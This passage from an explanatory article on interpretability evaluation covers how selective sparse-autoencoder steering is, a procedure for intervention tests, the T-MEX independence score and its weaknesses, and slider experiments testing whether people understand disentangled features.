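| Standard | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
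| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

These ratios have no upper limit, and a ratio of 1 means that the effect on the intended value equals the sum of all the unintended effects. The four concepts have 11 values in total, and each value is compared with the seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a feature that changed everything equally would score about 0.13. The mean selectivities are two to nearly seven times that, so steering did favour the intended concept, though rarely by enough to leave the others unchanged.

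Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering worse. TopK's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

The researchers also steered two features at once to see whether they interacted. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Features can therefore have additive effects without being selective, as features 1 and 3 do in the example with the disc. Additivity was probably unavoidable for the SSAEs. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, the same layer the linear probe uses, and a linear probe's response to two added directions is always the sum of its responses to each. The other autoencoders used a middle layer, so their additivity is evidence about the model.

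The experiment may have made steering look less selective than it is. It set features to five times their maximum, which is far outside their normal range, and it changed only one feature at a time, although reading a concept well took about ten. The results show that a clean correlation is not enough to justify steering with one feature, but they leave open whether steering with groups of features would be more selective.

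### Running an intervention test

The same approach works for any network whose features a tester can change and whose output reveals the factors:

1. **State the expected effects.** Write down which factors each feature or group should change. Some side effects are correct. In the circuit with the resistor, for example, changing the temperature should change the resistance too.
2. **Choose the features on separate data.** Pick the feature that correlates most with each factor, then repeat the test with the feature to which the output is most sensitive. These may differ. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, which found almost no overlap between features that detect a concept in the input and features that control it in the output.
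3. **Change one feature by a set amount.** One standard deviation up and one down is a sensible start, because it stays within the normal range. Then try larger amounts. With a sparse autoencoder, add its original reconstruction error back to the activations, so that only the intended change affects the output.
4. **Measure every factor, not just the intended one.** Express each change in standard deviations of that factor to make the columns comparable. If a probe does the measuring, train it on data with uncorrelated factors and check that the probe for one factor ignores the others.
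5. **Average over many inputs.** Record both the mean change and the mean absolute change. A feature that moves the disc left in half the images and right in the other half has a mean effect of zero.
6. **Build the matrix.** Use one row per feature and one column per factor, and put the correlation matrix beside it in the same order.
7. **Add controls.** Change random directions by the same amount to see how much any disturbance of that size affects each factor. Then change whole groups of features together.

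Each row can then be read as follows:

| Correlates with | Changes | What a label on the feature supports |
|---|---|---|
| one factor | the same factor | reading the factor and changing it |
| one factor | several factors | reading only, unless its whole group is selective |
| one factor | nothing | reading only; the network may ignore the feature or have copies of it |
| no factor | one factor | changing only |

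One way to summarise a row is to divide the intended effect by the sum of all effects. This fraction is easier to interpret than the selectivity ratio because it always lies between 0 and 1. In the disc example, it is 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. Calculating the selectivity ratio for feature 2 would require dividing by zero.

### T-MEX and the stated pattern

T-MEX starts from a pattern stated in advance, as an intervention test does, but its conditional independence tests need only recorded values of the features and factors.

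MCC always compares features with the same ideal, one feature per factor, while T-MEX lets the tester choose the ideal. If a theorem guarantees that one channel holds z₁ and another holds some mix of z₂ and z₃, the tester can specify exactly that pattern, and T-MEX doesn't penalize the second channel for the mix.

Yao and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with three hidden factors, z₁, z₂ and z₃, that influence one another. One feature was supposed to carry only z₁. Network A was fully trained, while network B was trained for only 51 steps. They made network C by adding 0.2 · z₂ − 0.1 · z₃ to A's feature. The table gives averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 samples.

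| Network | T-MEX (lower is better) | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

A's feature predicts z₂ and z₃ well only because those factors are related to z₁. Judging by R², C looks less contaminated by z₂ and z₃ than A, but it is actually more contaminated, as T-MEX correctly indicates. A's T-MEX score is also close to the 0.1 expected by chance, since two of the three tests have no effect to detect and each has a 5% risk of a false positive.

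However, comparing B and C shows a weakness in T-MEX, which counts unwanted dependences but does not measure how strong they are. B's feature follows z₃ almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, while C's still mostly follows z₁, at 0.97, yet B gets the better score. With enough samples, a slight dependence on a second factor counts as much as an equal dependence on both. A tester should therefore also report the strength of each dependence.

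Features with lower T-MEX scores were more useful for correcting an estimate of one variable's effect on another, because the corrected estimate was less biased. The researchers also scored 2,400 networks trained to recognise grooming in videos of ants, as part of estimating how an exposure affects grooming. Among the networks with more than 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX score of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates than those with a score of 1 (p = 0.0047).

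Joshi and colleagues later included T-MEX in their stress tests, using a reversed scale on which a perfect representation scores about 1. With five or more factors, correct features scored near 1 however strongly the factors were correlated, which was not true of MIG. But T-MEX needed about 500 samples to be reliable. In their summary, it fails two of the four requirements, those on missing factors and extra features, and only partly meets the other two. The result for extra features is doubtful, because a figure caption in the same paper describes T-MEX as more robust to them.

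When one factor is an exact function of another, it follows from the definition that T-MEX will report errors in a correct representation. For example, if z₂ is the cube of z₁, fixing either one also fixes the other. A perfect feature for z₁ then shows no dependence on z₁ once z₂ is fixed, and the same happens to the feature for z₂, so T-MEX records two errors. Removing redundant factors before testing avoids these errors. Long lists of factors are also a problem, because tests of conditional independence become less able to detect real dependence as more variables are fixed.

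T-MEX cannot replace an intervention test. Joshi and colleagues describe it as measuring how features respond to interventions on factors, but the test as defined makes no interventions. In the example with three features, each feature depends on exactly one factor, so T-MEX would be 0 apart from chance errors, even though changing feature 1 changes the position estimate.

### Do people understand separated features better?

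Disentanglement scores involve no people, so they cannot show by themselves that anyone understands the features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured understanding by having people change the features themselves. Each participant sees an image, a target image and one slider per feature. Moving a slider changes the first image immediately, and the participant tries to make it match the target. People who know what each slider does should succeed more often and faster.

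The main experiment used two data sets, dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines curve is the sum of a straight line and a wave, with five factors: the line's slope and height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, 15 people recruited online tried three models with five features each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model controlled directly by the true factors. They had to reach 90% agreement with the target on each question, but could skip it after trying for 30 seconds.

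| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

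MIG and DCI both ranked the models in the same order as human performance on both data sets. With three models, random rankings would match on both data sets one time in 36. The size of a score was less informative. On dSprites, going from the autoencoder to the VAE raised MIG by only 0.06 but more than tripled the share of questions people solved. The VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines had the same DCI score, but people found the Sinelines one much easier.

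Interviews help explain the difference. One participant noticed that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally, so each mixed horizontal and vertical position. The participant found this confusing and had to experiment. On Sinelines, the VAE had separate features for slope and height, and another participant identified both quickly.

A more familiar test gave misleading results. Participants saw example images for low, medium and high values of one feature, then judged which level a new image showed. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching them was trivial, while the lowest and highest phases of a wave look nearly identical because phase is circular. One participant said that ideas about what the features meant were irrelevant to the answers. Galleries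 like these are common in papers on disentanglement, but a good result with them doesn't prove that people understand the features.

Ross and colleagues also considered whether luck could explain the slider results, since models that can draw fewer different images might be easier to match by chance. This may have helped in some cases, but the true-factor model for Sinelines was the easiest to use even though it can reproduce every curve exactly.

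They also tested people on handwritten digits, which have no complete list of true factors. People solved 38% of questions with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN, 62% with β-TCVAE and 73% with a version of β-TCVAE trained with labels to put the digit's identity in its own feature. These figures exclude anyone who solved no questions. With ten features, that left 42% of the people who tried the autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the model with labels, so the real gap between these two is probably larger than reported. The labelled model's gain may come more from its digit selector than from disentanglement in general, since every participant interviewed mentioned the selector.

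Some evidence conflicts with this study. Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Abdi and colleagues in which disentanglement scores were inconsistent with a qualitative assessment of the same representations.

### From disentanglement to interpretability

The argument for treating disentanglement as evidence of interpretability is that a feature carrying only one factor needs only one label. Mahon and colleagues even define disentangled neurons as ones that each represent a single property a person can interpret, such as colour or size. But a disentanglement score measures only how well features match the tester's list of factors, and that list can include factors that mean nothing to people. The visible effect of one factor can also depend on another. In Sinelines, changing the frequency has almost no visible effect when the amplitude is near zero, however cleanly the model separates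 the two. The argument works when people already understand the factors and can see the effect of each one.

The slider experiments add direct evidence, since people did better with models that scored higher. But one of the three models was perfect by construction and another was chosen as a bad example, which makes a correct ranking fairly easy. The results still give some support for relying on large differences in score, because the VAE was not an extreme case and came out in the middle both times. They don't show that a network scoring 0.45 is easier to understand than one scoring 0.40.

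The steering results count against the inference, because steering features that looked well separated still changed several concepts. Whether these side effects matter depends on the purpose of the interpretation. Someone who only wants to detect past tense in a sentence needs a feature that tracks it reliably, and side effects of steering don't matter. But explaining why the network behaves as it does, or correcting it, depends on what a feature does. For those purposes, a disentanglement score is a reason to run an intervention test but can't replace it.

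Another objection is that a long list of features is hard to understand even when the features are separate. In interviews about the digit model trained with labels, participants rated their understanding of its features 3.6 out of 5 when it had five features and 2.4 when it had ten. Ross and colleagues suggest that a representation with 100 features may exceed anyone's working memory unless only a few matter at a time. Sparse autoencoders are designed so that only a few features matter for each input. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to explain one output, but a person who wants to describe the whole network still has thousands of labels to check.
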